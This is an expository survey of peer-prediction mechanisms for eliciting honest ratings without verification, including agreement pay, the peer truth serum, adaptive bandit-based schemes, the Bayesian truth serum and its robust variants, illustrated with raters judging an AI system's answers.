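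Suppose a rater can tell a false citation from a gap in the argument, but peers are equally likely to call either kind of answer "bad". No scheme can give this rater a strict incentive to report which flaw the answer has. The designer can still ask whether the answer is good or bad, because Zhang and Chen's result covers only questions where each signal has a different honest answer.

Zhang and Chen give a scheme that works for all other structures. It treats each report as a joint forecast of everyone else's reports and applies a strictly proper scoring rule. The joint forecast matters when, for example, two raters each see a separate coin toss and a third learns only whether the tosses matched. The third rater's signal gives no information about either toss alone but a great deal about the pair, so this scheme works for that rater where peer prediction with one peer would fail.

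Zhang and Chen think most real situations fall within the set, but their scheme requires complete knowledge of the belief structure. They also offer a second scheme that asks extra questions instead and covers slightly fewer structures.

### What agreement can reliably bring out

In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove that no scheme is truthful for every belief structure if its payments don't depend on that structure. They consider an expert whose peers cannot tell the relevant situations apart. The peers behave the same way in every situation, so the same report pays the expert best in all of them. This theorem is broader than Radanovic and Faltings's because it also covers schemes that ask extra questions. But it relies on an extreme case that Zhang and Chen's set excludes, whereas two ordinary crowds are enough to make an answer-only scheme fail.

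Yet simple agreement games have worked well. The ESP Game, a picture-labelling game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. To explain this, Waggoner and Chen (2014) conclude in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that paying players for agreement elicits their common knowledge rather than everything each player knows. Something is common knowledge if all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. If both players can always tell dogs from other things, then "dog" is common knowledge whenever the picture shows one, but "dachshund" is not if one of them cannot recognise the breed.

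Waggoner and Chen prove that agreement pay always has an equilibrium in which players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Players who rely only on common knowledge all give the same answer, so anyone who gives a different one earns less. This holds for any question and any belief structure. No scheme can guarantee more precise answers without some assumption about what players know.

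The ESP Game suits this result because it asks about things that most people recognise. Players may also enter several words and score if any of them match, so adding "dachshund" to a list that includes "dog" carries no penalty. Agreeing on an arbitrary word would score just as well, but the game pairs players at random, which leaves them only the picture to coordinate on. Changing the scoring could not have ruled out agreement on arbitrary words. Waggoner and Chen prove that every scheme with a finite list of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone ignores what they see, they are playing an ordinary game with known payoffs, and a theorem of John Nash guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium.

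Players who reason about one another may also fail to reach the answer that common knowledge supports. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, two raters, Ana and Ben, check an AI system's answer for errors. The answer is sound with probability 0.40. With probability 0.35 it has an error that only Ana can spot, and with probability 0.25 it has one that both can spot. When Ben sees no error, he thinks the answer is probably sound (0.40/0.75 = 0.53), so his honest report is "sound". When Ana finds an error, she puts the chance that Ben has missed it at 0.35/0.60 = 0.58, so paying for agreement rewards her for saying "sound". If Ben works this out, he expects Ana to say "sound" every time and says it too, even when he has seen the error. Both then approve every answer, although 60% of them contain errors. Waggoner and Chen show that when players instead estimate an average and lose pay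 according to the squared distance between their estimates, the same kind of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer.

Agreement pay guarantees much less for uncertain judgements than for pictures of dogs. In the running example, a rater who saw "good" can never rule out that a peer saw "bad", so neither signal is common knowledge. The raters' only common knowledge is the prior, under which the answer is sound with probability 0.7. The equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen guarantee is therefore the uninformative one, in which everyone always says "good".

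## Learning the right payment from the reports

The raters in the running example and the strict crowd need different payments, and a designer who asks only for answers cannot tell in advance which crowd is answering. But a designer who needs many reports can try one payment on the first raters, look at their reports, and then try another. Most schemes that do this build on the peer truth serum, which the designer can adjust by changing the assumed frequency of each answer.

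### The honest range

The peer truth serum pays a rater c/P(x) for matching a peer on answer x, and nothing for a mismatch. P is a reference distribution, which lists an expected frequency for each answer, and c sets the scale of the payments. If the peer is honest, a rater who saw x expects c × Pr(y|x)/P(y) from reporting y. Honesty is therefore the best choice if, for every other answer y,

Pr(x|x)/P(x) > Pr(y|x)/P(y)

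With two answers, raters are honest exactly when the cutoff, P(good), lies between their two possible beliefs about the peer. This honest range is 0.54 to 0.82 in the running example and 0.30 to 0.45 for the strict crowd. If P(good) is below the range, a match on "good" pays so well that even raters who saw "bad" say "good". If it is above the range, everyone says "bad".

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) gives a reason for dividing by P(x). Suppose the designer publishes the share of each answer so far, uses these shares as P, and applies the logarithmic rule to score them as a forecast of a peer's report. After t reports, one more report of x changes that score by about (1/P(x) − 1)/t if the peer also says x, and by −1/t if not. The −1/t appears in both cases, so it cannot affect what the rater does. Dropping it leaves the peer truth serum, which therefore pays each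 report for how much it improves the forecast.

A suitable P always exists if the raters share a prior and observe items in the same way. Radanovic and Faltings prove this in *Partial Truthfulness*. With two answers, the condition puts P(x)/P(y) above Pr(x|y)/Pr(y|y) and below Pr(x|x)/Pr(y|x). There is room between these limits if

Pr(x|x) × Pr(y|y) > Pr(y|x) × Pr(x|y)

which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the running example, the two sides are 0.377 and 0.097. The proof for more answers uses a similar inequality for every cycle of answers.

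The right P need not match how often raters see each signal. Suppose raters can report "no flaw", "small flaw" or "big flaw", and see these in 78%, 20% and 2% of sound answers and in 40%, 30% and 30% of unsound ones. If 70% of answers are sound, the overall frequencies are about 67%, 23% and 10%. When a rater sees a small flaw, their probability that a peer also saw one rises from 0.23 to 0.24, while their probability that a peer saw a big one rises from 0.10 to 0.13. If the designer sets P to the true frequencies, this rater expects 1.25c for reporting a big flaw and 1.04c for reporting honestly. If the designer instead sets P to 64%, 21% and 15%, raters expect the most from reporting honestly, whichever signal they see.

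### Disagreement as a sign of honesty

Radanovic and Faltings call their scheme AdaPTS, short for adaptive peer truth serum. Raters arrive in groups of a fixed size. The designer picks a P for each group, pays the group according to the peer truth serum, and uses its reports to choose the next group's P. The designer never learns what anyone saw, so needs some visible sign that a group was honest.

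Disagreement distinguishes honest raters from raters who have dropped an answer, because honest raters disagree more often. Suppose all the raters merge signals by the same rule, such as reporting "good" whatever they see. Two raters who saw the same thing still give the same report, and some who saw different things now match as well.

Some raters also answer carelessly. Suppose 10% of reports are random, with "good" and "bad" equally likely. Two honest raters disagree 27% of the time, and a pair of reports that includes a random one disagrees half the time. Both reports are deliberate in 81% of pairs, so the average disagreement under honesty is

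0.81 × 0.27 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.31

When all the other raters give the same answer, only the random reports cause disagreement, and the average is 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095. Four candidate values of P(good) would give these results:

| P(good) | Pay for matching on "good" | Pay for matching on "bad" | Deliberate reports | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 8.00c | 1.14c | All "good" | 0.095 |
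| 0.375 | 2.67c | 1.60c | All "good" | 0.095 |
| 0.625 | 1.60c | 2.67c | Honest | 0.31 |
| 0.875 | 1.14c | 8.00c | All "bad" | 0.095 |

The 0.31 is an average over sound and unsound answers. If every group judges the same AI answer, honest raters disagree at a rate of 0.24 if it is sound and 0.48 if it is not, both well above 0.095. The same four candidates also work for the strict crowd, whose reports would disagree at a rate of 0.41 at 0.375 and 0.095 at the other three. The designer therefore doesn't have to know which crowd is answering.

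Random reports would slightly distort the payments, because a rater sometimes matches one by luck. To cancel this, the designer deducts 0.05c/P(x) from anyone who reports x. The designer can estimate the rate of random reports from a trial group. If P(good) is tiny, all deliberate raters say "good", so any "bad" reports are random. These make up half of all random reports, so doubling their share of the total gives the rate.

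### Choosing among the candidates

The designer now has a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to play the best one as often as possible, but can learn a machine's average payout only by playing it. Here the machines are the candidate values of P, and the payout is the disagreement within a group.

Radanovic and Faltings use a standard algorithm called UCB1. It tries every candidate once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

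average disagreement so far + √(2 ln t / number of groups that had this candidate)

where t is the number of groups so far. The second term is large for candidates with few trials, so the algorithm gives them another chance. It shrinks as trials accumulate, and the candidate with the most disagreement then wins most of the time. The ln t grows without limit, however, so no candidate is ever ruled out for good.

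For the four candidates above, a rough calculation that treats the average disagreements as exact gives:

| Groups so far | Groups that had a wrong candidate | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1,260 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,650 | 0.2% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of groups adds only a few hundred bad ones. But the search produces many bad groups at the start, so a designer with a few hundred groups would gain little from it.

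The search does not set c, which must be large enough to make raters look at the item at all. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) uses a bandit algorithm for that problem. The mechanism's designer doesn't know how skilled the workers are or how burdensome they find the effort, and learns from their labels which reward best balances effort against total pay.

### The dishonesty limit

The designer of a scheme that asks raters only for their answers may know too little to write one truthful payment rule. For this case, Radanovic and Faltings define the dishonesty limit as the smallest expected number of dishonest reports that any such scheme can achieve in equilibrium. They prove that this limit grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of raters.

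UCB1 provides the upper bound because its expected number of inferior choices grows logarithmically and each one affects a single group of fixed size. The proof of the lower bound uses two crowds and two payments, each of which is truthful for only one crowd. Reports are noisy, so no finite number of them proves which crowd is answering. A designer who settled permanently on one payment would have some chance of choosing the wrong one, so the expected number of lies would grow in proportion to n. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a bandit algorithm that does well on every problem has to try inferior machines on the order of log N times in N plays.

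The brief lower-bound proof treats the designer's problem as a bandit with no further structure, but extra knowledge could help. Suppose the designer knew that honest raters disagree at least 20% of the time and dishonest ones at most 10%. Each honest group would then add to the evidence that its payment works, and the expected number of times the designer returns to a wrong candidate would stay bounded however many raters took part.

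Because the number of lies grows so slowly, their share approaches zero. Excluding random reports, the expected gap between the reported share of each answer and the share of raters who really saw it is at most of order (log n)/n. The share of random reports doesn't approach zero. In the running example, they would keep the reported share of "good" at 0.725 instead of 0.75, so the designer has to correct for them using the estimated rate.

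Raters also lie in whole groups. A few lying groups hardly affect the total if all the groups judge the same item. But if each group judges a different item, an item whose group had a wrong candidate gets no useful judgement, and later groups' honest reports cannot make up for that, since they concern other items.

### What the guarantee assumes

AdaPTS needs at least one candidate inside the honest range, so the designer must know the range's minimum width. Candidates 0.25 apart are close enough for the running example, whose range is 0.28 wide. If flaws are so hard to spot that a rater's two possible beliefs differ by only 0.005, the designer needs about 200 candidates. The number of candidates also grows with the number of possible answers. On a five-point scale, there are 3,876 distributions in which every share is a positive multiple of 5%. Frongillo and colleagues study raters whose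 impressions vary continuously, so there is no gap between beliefs for a candidate to fall into.

Raters must also have stable beliefs. Frongillo and Witkowski point out that the peer truth serum doesn't require a common prior, only that every rater's beliefs satisfy its condition. With P(good) at 0.625 and the 0.9 and 0.4 unchanged, that condition holds for any prior probability of a sound answer between 0.27 and 0.83. But if the AI system improves until raters expect 90% of its answers to be sound, their honest range moves to 0.70–0.88, and the candidate that used to work now makes everyone say "good". The logarithmic bound no longer applies either, because it assumes that the best candidate stays the same.

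A rater who returns many times may care which candidate the designer uses next. If c is constant, a rater earns 8c per match when everyone says "good" at 0.125, compared with an average of 1.29c for reporting honestly at 0.625. Such raters would gain if they could make 0.625 look bad, for example by all giving the same answer whenever the designer tries it.

The theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. In it, raters are honest whenever honesty is an equilibrium, and otherwise settle on a rule that never uses at least one answer. But raters don't have to behave this way. They could all say "good" at 0.625 too, and every candidate would then look equally bad. We also cannot use disagreement to distinguish honesty from swapped labels. In the running example at 0.375, it is an equilibrium for everyone to say "good" when they saw "bad" and "bad" when they saw "good", and their disagreement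 is 0.31, the same as when they are honest.

Careless raters may favour one answer. Suppose 20% always say "good", and the rest respond to the payments. If the rest all say "bad", 32% of pairs disagree, compared with 25% if they are honest, so the search would settle on a dishonest candidate. For this case, Radanovic and Faltings replace disagreement with

(highest share − observed share) × (observed share − lowest share)

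where the highest and lowest shares of "good" are those seen under any candidate. Here they are 1.0 and 0.2. Honesty gives a share of 0.8 and a product of 0.12, while the dishonest candidates give zero. The designer has to estimate the two extremes along the way, and the guarantee weakens from logarithmic to merely slower than n.

Raters near the edge of the honest range may also switch at different times, and a mixture of honest and dishonest raters can disagree a lot. The proposed remedy is to split each group in two, pay the halves with slightly different values of P, and penalise a candidate if the amount of disagreement differs between the halves, since a small change in P should make no difference in the middle of the honest range. Radanovic and Faltings leave resistance to collusion for future work.

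Their proof also assumes that each group reaches its equilibrium at once, whereas people may adjust gradually. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study pairs of raters who learn from their earnings over many rounds. Raters have no regret if, in the long run, no fixed strategy would have earned them more per round. Feng and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee honesty under any scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, because two raters can have no regret while ignoring what they see. They also show that raters who follow certain learning rules converge, to honesty or to swapped labels, under a scheme that compares reports across tasks.

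### Letting raters see the running result

In an online poll, the raters can do some of the learning. Jurca and Faltings (2008), in *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls*, publish the share R of "yes" answers so far. They pay c(1 − R) for matching on "yes" and cR for matching on "no". These are the peer truth serum's payments with P = R, both multiplied by R(1 − R).

Jurca and Faltings give the example of a poll on whether the US economy will enter a recession without a cut in interest rates. People who believe it will expect 70% of respondents to say "yes", and people who don't expect 60%. If the published share of "yes" answers is between 60% and 70%, both groups answer honestly. If it is 50%, everyone says "yes", and if it is 80%, everyone says "no". These lies push the share back towards the honest range. Later reports move the share less and less, so eventually it cannot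 jump over the range. Honest answers then show later participants what others think, and Jurca and Faltings prove that the published share converges to the true share.

A report may push the share past the range, so the next participant has a reason to give the opposite answer. Participants may therefore ask for a later peer, who answers when the share is back within limits they choose.

Participants have less reason to be honest as the poll collects more honest answers. A participant who lies loses at most c times the width of the honest range. In the example, that width is 0.1 at the start. After 90 honest answers, it is only 0.01, because one more opinion hardly changes anyone's expectations. The designer would have to raise c tenfold to keep the incentive as strong as it was at the start.

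Small coalitions can also be a problem. With the published share at 0.65, as in the example, a coalition of about 11% can be enough to make a false "no" profitable. If everyone agrees to say "no", however, the share falls towards zero and so does the payment for matching on "no". Jurca and Faltings also doubt that any such scheme can stop one person from answering under several names.

Raters must read the published share and learn from it. Suppose many raters judge one sound answer in the running example. Honest raters would say "good" 90% of the time, so the share would rise above 0.82. Raters who ignored the share and kept their original beliefs would then do best by saying "bad". AdaPTS avoids this problem because it doesn't use the share of each answer as P.

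Faltings and colleagues extend the idea to more than two answers and allow what they call helpful lies, which never add to an answer that is already over-represented. Suppose the published shares of "good", "fair" and "poor" start at a third each, while the true shares are 55%, 40% and 5%. A rater who saw "poor" thinks a peer has a 0.4 chance of seeing "good", 0.4 of seeing "fair" and 0.2 of seeing "poor". This rater expects to earn twice as much by saying "good" or "fair" as by telling the truth, and either answer brings the published shares closer to the true ones. But raters who lie this way often end up all giving the same under-represented answer, which they can do without looking at the item.

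For the published shares to converge, raters' priors must be informed, meaning they are never on the wrong side of a published share. If the share of "good" is too low, for instance, raters must not think it too high. Faltings and colleagues prove that without this condition, no answer-only scheme converges for all raters who satisfy the serum's condition. Mistaken raters would push the shares the wrong way, and the designer couldn't tell them from well-informed ones. With three or more answers, raters must also share a prior.

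They tested the scheme on Swissnoise, a public forecasting site, by randomly assigning users to the peer truth serum or to a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. This supports the scheme's use for forecasts, but it doesn't show that each user was honest.

### Waiting until the frequencies are known

In *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*, Witkowski and Parkes (2013) also learn from the frequency of reports, but they delay the payments. The designer collects answers until their frequencies are accurate enough before scoring them with the shadowing method. They give a bound on how many reports this takes. The delay avoids the problem they raised with using past ratings, because the data come from raters who already expect payments that reward truthful reports. If the others are honest, the frequencies will be right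 by the time the designer pays.

In the running example, the estimated frequency of "good" has to fall between 0.54 and 0.82, and the true value is 0.75. With 100 independent reports on different items, the estimate typically misses by about 0.04, which is more than half the margin on the upper side. With 1,000 reports, it misses by about 0.014. More data would not help with the small and big flaws, because both the shadowing method and the peer truth serum reward a lie there even when they use the true frequencies.

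### Starting from checked answers

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent scheme that keeps raters honest while it learns their beliefs. The designer first obtains the true answers to some tasks and pays raters for matching them. These reports are honest, so they give a first estimate of how raters' signals are correlated. The designer then stops checking answers and pays raters by comparing their reports with one another, generously enough to keep them honest even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. As reports accumulate, the estimate improves and the designer can pay less.

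In one of the paper's examples, two raters label pictures as cats or tigers with 90% accuracy, and looking at a picture costs a rater 0.10. The smallest payments that cover this cost are 5/32 when the two labels match and minus 5/32 when they don't, which earn an honest rater exactly 0.10 on average. If the raters are only 80% accurate, they earn about 0.06 and have no reason to take part. Payments of 1 and minus 1 work for any accuracy from 66% to 100%, but cost the designer an average of 0.64 per rater when accuracy is 90%.

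Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, honesty remains the best choice throughout. Over T tasks with N raters, the designer pays more than the cost of the raters' effort, by an amount that grows roughly as N√T. No scheme of this kind can do better in the worst case. AdaPTS needs no checked answers, but it learns by making some groups lie.

The method can require many initial checks. For the cats and tigers, with a million pictures and a 5% allowance for failure, the paper's formula requires about 8,600 checked pictures. The designer must also know a lower limit on how often the rarest label occurs and how accurate the first estimate has to be, which depends on how much the raters' beliefs differ after different signals. The proof covers only raters whose accuracy stays the same and who care only about the current task. Raters who also cared about later tasks might misreport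 now to keep the designer uncertain, since uncertainty makes the later payments generous.

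## Asking raters to predict one another

A designer can ask raters for their beliefs instead of inferring them from a long series of reports. Each rater gives a judgement and predicts how the other raters will answer. A designer who collects only answers and must learn the right payment has to tolerate a number of lies that grows with log n. Asking for predictions instead requires a second report from each rater.

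Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) introduced the idea of asking raters to predict one another's answers. Its scheme was the first to reward honest answers without requiring the designer to know the raters' prior.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In the running example, an honest rater who saw "good" answers "good" and predicts that 82% of the others will say "good". An honest rater who saw "bad" answers "bad" and predicts that 54% of the others will say "good". The serum scores the answer and the prediction separately.

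The prediction score compares the rater's prediction with the shares of each answer in the crowd. It adds up the following over all possible answers:

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero. This scoring method is a version of the logarithmic rule, so raters do best by stating the shares they really expect.

The information score depends on the rater's answer:

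ln(actual share of that answer / average predicted share of that answer)

The average here is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the crowd predicted. The rater's total is the prediction score plus α times the information score, where α is a number the designer chooses.

If a very large crowd reports honestly, the information scores in the running example are:

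| The AI's answer is | "Good": actual and predicted share | "Bad": actual and predicted share | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90%, 79% | 10%, 20% | 0.135 | −0.682 |
| Unsound | 40%, 64% | 60%, 32% | −0.467 | 0.641 |

A rater who saw "bad" thinks the answer is sound with probability 0.28, and so expects

honest: 0.28 × (−0.682) + 0.72 × 0.641 = 0.27

lying: 0.28 × 0.135 + 0.72 × (−0.467) = −0.30

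A rater who saw "good" expects to score 0.04 by answering honestly and −0.47 by lying. Unlike agreement pay, the serum doesn't reward the rater who saw "bad" for lying, because it compares how many people say "bad" with how many people predicted would say it. This rater expects 46% of the crowd to say "bad" and knows that everyone who saw "good" will predict only 18%. In general, raters who saw a signal think it is more common than other raters do, so each rater expects the crowd to underestimate how common their own answer is.

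Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, explain the information score as the improvement from one prediction of the rater's answer to a better one. The first is a peer's prediction. The second is the actual share, which is what someone who knew the truth would have predicted. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(my answer | truth) / Pr(my answer | peer's signal) = Pr(truth | my answer, peer's signal) / Pr(truth | peer's signal)

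The score is the logarithm of the left side. Only the numerator on the right depends on the rater's answer, and it is the probability that someone who knew both the rater's signal and the peer's would assign to the truth. The serum therefore scores each answer as a forecast of the truth under the logarithmic rule, although the designer never learns the truth, and an honest answer gives the best forecast.

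The serum also protects against raters who all say "good" and predict that everyone will. Their answer is exactly as common as predicted, so both their scores are zero. Honest raters in the example gain 0.097 on average from the information score and lose 0.097 on the prediction score, so their total score is above zero if α is greater than 1.

### What the serum assumes

The designer doesn't need to know the raters' prior, but the raters must share it. Suppose one rater thinks the AI system is right nine times in ten and knows that everyone else says seven in ten. After seeing "bad", this rater still thinks the answer is sound with probability 0.6, and expects −0.15 from answering honestly and −0.11 from lying. The predictions make the assumption easy to test, since raters who share a prior and give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann found no study that reported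 this test, and notes that people in published datasets often have very different priors.

The serum also assumes that raters' signals are independent given the truth and that all raters observe items in the same way. "The truth" then has to include anything that affects many raters at once, such as a persuasive tone. A few specialists in a crowd of generalists violate the second assumption. If only the specialists can see a flaw, "bad" will be about as common as the generalists predicted, so the specialists gain little by reporting the flaw.

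Finally, the crowd must be large. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows how the serum can reward lying when there are only three raters. The small-group version scores a rater against one peer using the reports of everyone else, plus one imaginary report of each answer to avoid shares of zero. With three raters, it uses one real report and two imaginary ones, so the "actual" share of "bad" is always a third or two thirds. In the running example, the matching predictions are 18% and 46%, so "bad" always looks surprisingly common. A rater who saw "good" therefore expects an information score of 0.57 for lying and −0.26 for honesty.

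This rater does better by answering honestly once there are at least ten raters. If flaws are so hard to spot that raters call 85% of unsound answers "good", it takes roughly 170 raters. The designer cannot work out how many are needed without knowing the raters' beliefs, and the serum was supposed to work without that knowledge.

### A version for three raters

The robust serum of Witkowski and Parkes uses the same two questions but works with any group of three or more raters, provided there are only two possible answers. It scores each rater using two others, a reference rater and a peer. The designer applies the shadowing method with the reference rater's prediction y in place of the expected frequency of "good". To forecast the peer's answer, the designer raises y if the rater being scored answered "good" and lowers it otherwise, in either case by the smaller of y and 1 − y.

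Under the quadratic rule, the cutoff is midway between the two possible forecasts, at y. This cutoff always suits the raters' beliefs, because the reference rater's prediction already takes account of one signal and the first rater's own signal would move it further:

| Reference rater predicts | Forecast if the rater says "good" | Forecast if the rater says "bad" | Belief after seeing "good" too | Belief after seeing "bad" too |
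|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The last two columns show what the rater would believe about the peer if they knew the reference rater's signal as well as their own. The rater doesn't know that signal, but honest answers still score higher on average in both rows, by 0.06 after seeing "good" and 0.17 after seeing "bad". If a designer knew the raters' beliefs and used the same quadratic rule, either lie would lower the average score by 0.08, so the robust serum loses little in this example by working without that knowledge.

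Each rater also earns a quadratic score for their own prediction. The total always lies between 0 and 2. Under the original serum, raters can end up owing money, and someone who predicts 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. A designer can run the robust serum as a continuing poll by scoring raters in groups of three and then publishing their answers.

The method's weakness is that raters who all say "good" and predict 100% collect the full 2 points each, while honest raters earn less because their predictions are imperfect. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget and giving whatever is left to one randomly chosen rater who is excluded from the scoring. The average payment is then the same whatever the raters report, so they neither gain nor lose by coordinating on "good".

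### More than two answers

Radanovic and Faltings extended the robust serum to more than two answers. Their scheme pays a rater for matching a peer and divides the payment by the probability the peer predicted for that answer. An honest peer who answers y has predicted y with probability Pr(y|y). A rater who saw x therefore expects a payment of 1 for answering x and Pr(y|x)/Pr(y|y) for answering y. Honesty earns more only if raters who saw y give y a higher probability than raters who saw any other answer do.

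That condition can fail even when signals are informative. In the earlier example with small and big flaws, a rater who saw a small flaw thinks there is a 0.24 chance that a peer saw one too. A rater who saw a big flaw puts the chance that a peer saw a small one at 0.29, because big flaws are stronger evidence that the answer is unsound. This rater expects 1.2 from reporting a small flaw and 1 from honestly reporting the big one.

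*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) removed the condition by penalising two raters who give the same answer but different predictions. Raters who share a prior and saw the same thing must make the same prediction. The size of the penalty depends on how far apart the predictions are.

Suppose a rater in the running example saw "bad" but says "good". Honestly predicting 54% would make them inconsistent with peers who saw "good" and predict 82%, while predicting 82% themselves would lower their prediction score. With quadratic scores and equal weights, their best compromise is to predict 64%, which still scores 0.03 less than honesty. The scheme works for small groups and can handle continuous signals, as long as the prior is smooth enough.

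### Rewarding a crowd for disagreeing

Raters can escape the consistency penalty by all saying "good" and predicting that 100% of raters will say it, and they then earn more than honest raters. Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* introduces the Disagreement Mechanism to prevent this. It needs at least six raters, divided into two groups of three or more. Each rater earns their score from the consistency scheme minus the other group's average score. A rater cannot influence the other group's scores, so subtracting them doesn't change anyone's best choice, but the crowd as a whole gains nothing from high scores.

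The designer then adds a bonus that depends on two other raters. If their answers differ, the bonus is the distance between their predictions, which the scheme measures as

D = Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two raters gave to each answer. If their answers are the same, the bonus is minus the square root of D. Honest raters in the running example give different answers 27% of the time, and D is then 0.094. When they agree, they also make the same prediction and D is zero. The bonus averages 0.025, compared with zero if everyone says "good" and predicts 100%.

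Collusion lowers the bonus because it makes the crowd's reports more alike. If raters sometimes say "good" after seeing "bad", their answers depend less on what they saw, so raters with different signals make more similar predictions. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays each rater strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy, except the one where everyone swaps the labels. They also prove that no scheme can make honesty pay more than swapping unless it uses knowledge of the prior, because a crowd in which everyone swaps "good" and "bad" gives the same reports as an honest crowd with the opposite beliefs.

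Besides a common prior, this guarantee requires that raters be interchangeable and that no signal be just a stronger version of another. Raters who use different strategies from one another may still earn more than honest raters, but the possible gain shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows.

### Asking before and after

All these schemes require raters to share a prior. Without one, a prediction doesn't reveal what the rater saw. For example, a rater with the usual prior who saw "bad" would predict that 54% will say "good", but so would a rater who thinks only 15% of the system's answers are sound and saw "good".

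In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes avoid assuming that raters share a prior by asking each rater to predict how likely a peer is to see "good", once before seeing the item and once after. If the probability rises, the rater must have seen "good", and if it falls, "bad". The designer then scores both predictions against what the peer's own two predictions imply the peer saw, so the method needs only two raters. Because a rater's pay depends only on the accuracy of these predictions, honesty is best whatever the peer's prior is, as long as the peer is honest.

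The incentive to be honest can be weak, though. In the running example, a rater who saw "good" raises their prediction from 0.75 to 0.82. If they instead state just under 0.75 the second time, the inferred signal changes to "bad" and they lose only 0.005. A careless rater who rounds both numbers to 0.8 reveals no signal. Witkowski and Parkes suggest still paying such a rater but not using them to score anyone else.

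A second version replaces the later prediction with a plain "good" or "bad". The designer moves the rater's first prediction up or down by a fixed amount δ and scores the result as a second forecast. The first prediction now affects two scores, which gives raters a reason to misstate it. If δ is 0.2, a rater whose real probability is 0.75 does best to state 0.70. The designer therefore makes this adjustment for raters, so that they do best to state 0.75. The designer needs to know only a lower limit on the gap between a rater's beliefs after the two signals. In the running example the gap is 0.28, and δ can be at most twice that.

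Both versions work only for questions with two possible answers, and the designer must be able to reach raters before they see the item. A travel site can ask customers when they book and again after their stay, and a conference can ask reviewers for a prediction from a paper's title and abstract. An opinion poll can't do this because people already have their opinions.

### Showing one rater another's answer

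Zhang and Chen again assume a common prior but allow raters to differ in what they observe and how well they observe it. All raters first report their signals. Each then sees one other rater's report and predicts everyone else's reports. A proper scoring rule determines two payments from the accuracy of this prediction, one to the rater who made it and one to the rater whose report they saw. The raters therefore do the calculation that the designer does in Miller and colleagues' ordinary peer prediction.

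Suppose the running example has three raters, and the first saw "bad" while the second saw "good". If the first rater honestly reports "bad", the second predicts a 0.63 chance that the third will say "good". If the first rater lies and reports "good", the second predicts 0.86, which is too high. Under the quadratic rule, lying lowers the first rater's score by about 0.05 on average, whichever signal they saw.

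The scheme works for any finite number of answers and any group of three or more raters. It requires that learning one rater's signal would sometimes change what another rater, who already has their own signal, predicts about the rest. But the predictions become difficult in larger groups. With five raters and three possible answers, each rater must give probabilities for 27 combinations of answers.

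Schoenebeck and Yu reduce the work by dividing it among three raters. A source and a target each report only their own judgement. An expert predicts the target's answer, then sees the source's answer and predicts again. The expert earns the logarithmic score of both predictions. In one version of the scheme, the source earns more if the second prediction is accurate, as in Zhang and Chen's. In the other, the target earns

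ln(second prediction for the target's answer / first prediction for the target's answer)

The designer decides at random which of the two is the source, so both have a reason to be honest.

The target's payment has the same form as the truth serum's information score, except that a single source's report improves the prediction, instead of the whole crowd's. In the running example, a target who saw "bad" expects 0.06 from honesty and −0.06 from lying, and one who saw "good" expects 0.01 and −0.11. These incentives are about a quarter as strong as those in a very large crowd. The argument by Bayes' rule also applies, with the source's report in place of the truth, but it works only for the logarithmic rule. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three answers in which a target paid by the quadratic rule earns 0.088 from honesty and 0.099 from always reporting the first answer as the second.

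The designer also pays the source an amount that depends only on the expert's first prediction, which the source cannot affect. This makes the three raters' total pay proportional to how much the source's answer reveals about the target's. In the example, the total averages 0.04 if the raters are honest and zero if their reports don't depend on what they saw. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty earns the group strictly more than any other equilibrium, except those in which the raters only relabel their answers.

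The raters may be quite different, like the three friends in the paper's example who judge a political debate by different standards. They still need a common prior that covers these differences, and the expert has to know who the target is. If the set of answers is finite, the scheme can also run in one round. The designer asks the expert to imagine that the source gave a particular report and to state just one probability, then pays for the prediction only if the source did give that report.

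| Scheme | What it asks | What raters must share | Raters needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Answer and prediction | Prior and way of observing | Many, depending on the prior | Honesty is an equilibrium and earns the most, apart from relabelling |
| Robust serum | One of two answers, and prediction | Prior and way of observing | 3 | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Robust serum for more answers | Answer and prediction | The same, and each answer must seem likeliest to those who saw it | 3 | Honesty is an equilibrium |
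| Consistency penalty | Answer and prediction | Prior, with interchangeable raters | A small group | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Disagreement Mechanism | Answer and prediction | Prior, with interchangeable raters | 6 | Honesty earns more than any other shared strategy in equilibrium, apart from relabelling |
| Before and after | Prediction, then prediction or one of two answers | No common prior | 2 | Honesty is an equilibrium whatever priors the peers have |
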